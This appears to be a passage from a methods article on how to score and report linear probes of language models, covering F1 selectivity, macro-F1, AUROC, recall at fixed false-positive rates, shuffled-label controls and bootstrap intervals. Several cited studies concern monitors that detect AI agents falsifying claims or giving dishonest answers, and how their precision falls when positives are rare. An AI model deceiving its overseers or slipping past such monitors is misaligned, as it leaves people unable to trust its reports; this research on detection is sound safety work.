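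Changing the prompt worked rather like moving a probe's threshold. When told to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases, seven models went from flagging most notes to flagging few on at least one test set. The models were mostly open, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and well behind the best current systems. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model Zhang and Beheshti tried, got 42.3% of pairs right on the 597-note set with an F1 of 0.66, slightly below Gemma 3-4B's average.

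### What recent probe studies report

Many probe studies from 2026 avoid positive-class F1. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used balanced accuracy in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, which probed five language models for facts that matter to blame, such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. They weighted the classes equally in training, which matches how balanced accuracy weights them in testing. Scores for intention and duty approached 90% in the larger models, while probes with shuffled labels stayed near 50%. The probes also beat a harder baseline, a classifier that used only the words of the story, at most layers in three of the five models.

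*Why2Speak* (2026), which probes models that must decide whether to intervene, uses macro-F1 as its main metric. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. With two classes, a frequency-matched guesser has an expected F1 of p on the positive class and 1 − p on the negative class, where p is the prevalence of the positive class. Its macro-F1 is therefore about 0.5 at any prevalence, so the score needs no separate prevalence correction for that guesser, although it still depends on the classification threshold.

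AUROC, the measure that Mehrafarin and Konstas used, needs no threshold, so a probe cannot raise it by labelling more items positive. It depends on the individual scores, so a confusion matrix is not enough to calculate it. But if the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with equal variance, the counts imply an AUROC of about 0.92 for the danger probe and about 0.94 for the egg probe. The egg probe would then be the better of the two, and its raw F1 would be lower because egg-layers are rare and its threshold is stricter.

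Recall at a fixed false-positive rate compares probes that are equally prone to false alarms, because the researcher sets each probe's threshold to produce the same rate. It also shows how many positives a probe catches at the threshold someone needs, which can be a minority even when the AUROC is high. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for falsified claims by AI agents. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

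Tyagi and Heimersheim reported both AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate for probes trained on one to ten positive examples. The probes used Gemma 2 9B's internal states to detect spam and Llama 3.3 70B's to detect dishonest answers. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, and raised recall by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC nearly disappeared. On text-message spam, which was not in the training data, the extra negatives raised AUROC slightly but lowered recall by 0.031.

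Those results are a reason not to discard negatives when positives are very scarce. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* discards negatives to balance its training data before reporting AUROC. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse.

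A monitor's precision would be far lower in use than on a balanced test set. If a probe finds half the positives at a 1% false-positive rate, 98% of its positive labels are correct on balanced data, but fewer than 5% are correct when only one item in 1,000 is positive.

AUROC needs controls and error bars as much as F1 does. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.488 for probes with shuffled labels, compared with 0.71–0.77 for real ones. But that mean covers all layers, and in one case a shuffled probe reached 0.622 at its best layer. Researchers who report the real probe at its best layer should select the control's layer in the same way.

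*Intention Collapse* (2026) omits some bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test set with replacement, because AUROC is undefined when a resample contains no positives. With three positives in a large test set, this happens in about 5% of resamples. Resampling positives and negatives separately would avoid the problem, but three positives would still be too few for a trustworthy interval. The intervals the paper does report can be very wide. One probe has an AUROC of 0.57 with an interval from 0.37 to 0.79.

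### A reporting procedure

No single number captures both how well a probe separates the classes and how freely it labels items positive. A researcher who reports F1 selectivity can let readers work out the rest by giving six things:

1. **The guesser.** Name it and print its formula. "Chance" could mean p, 2p/(1 + p) or 2pq/(p + q).
2. **The prevalence.** Give p for each attribute in the test data, with the number of positives in each test set.
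3. **The positive rate.** Give q together with precision and recall, or simply print the four counts. If q is far from p, add the rate-matched selectivity or the Matthews correlation.
4. **The threshold.** State its value, any class weights, and which data the researcher used to choose them.
5. **The trained control.** Say what the shuffle keeps fixed, how many shuffles there were and how far their scores ranged. The control should go through the same choice of layer, penalty and threshold as the real probe, and its positive rate belongs in the report too. Jiang offers a good model, with ten shuffles spread across three separately trained networks and the range of control scores printed beside the computed baseline.
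6. **The uncertainty.** Give an interval for each attribute, and for the difference between two encoders if the claim is that one is better. Resampling the same items for both encoders keeps that comparison fair.

For comparisons between attributes, AUROC or F1 at a stated common prevalence should accompany the selectivity.

At a threshold of 0.5, the "is dangerous" probe had a positive rate of 0.162, close to the prevalence of 0.161 (299 of 1,854). Its precision, recall and raw F1 were all 0.67, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.71 for F1. Subtracting the frequency-matched guesser's F1 of 0.16 gives an F1 selectivity of 0.51. An always-positive classifier would have had a raw F1 of 0.28. Running the trained control would add its average F1, the range of its F1 over the shuffles and its positive rate.
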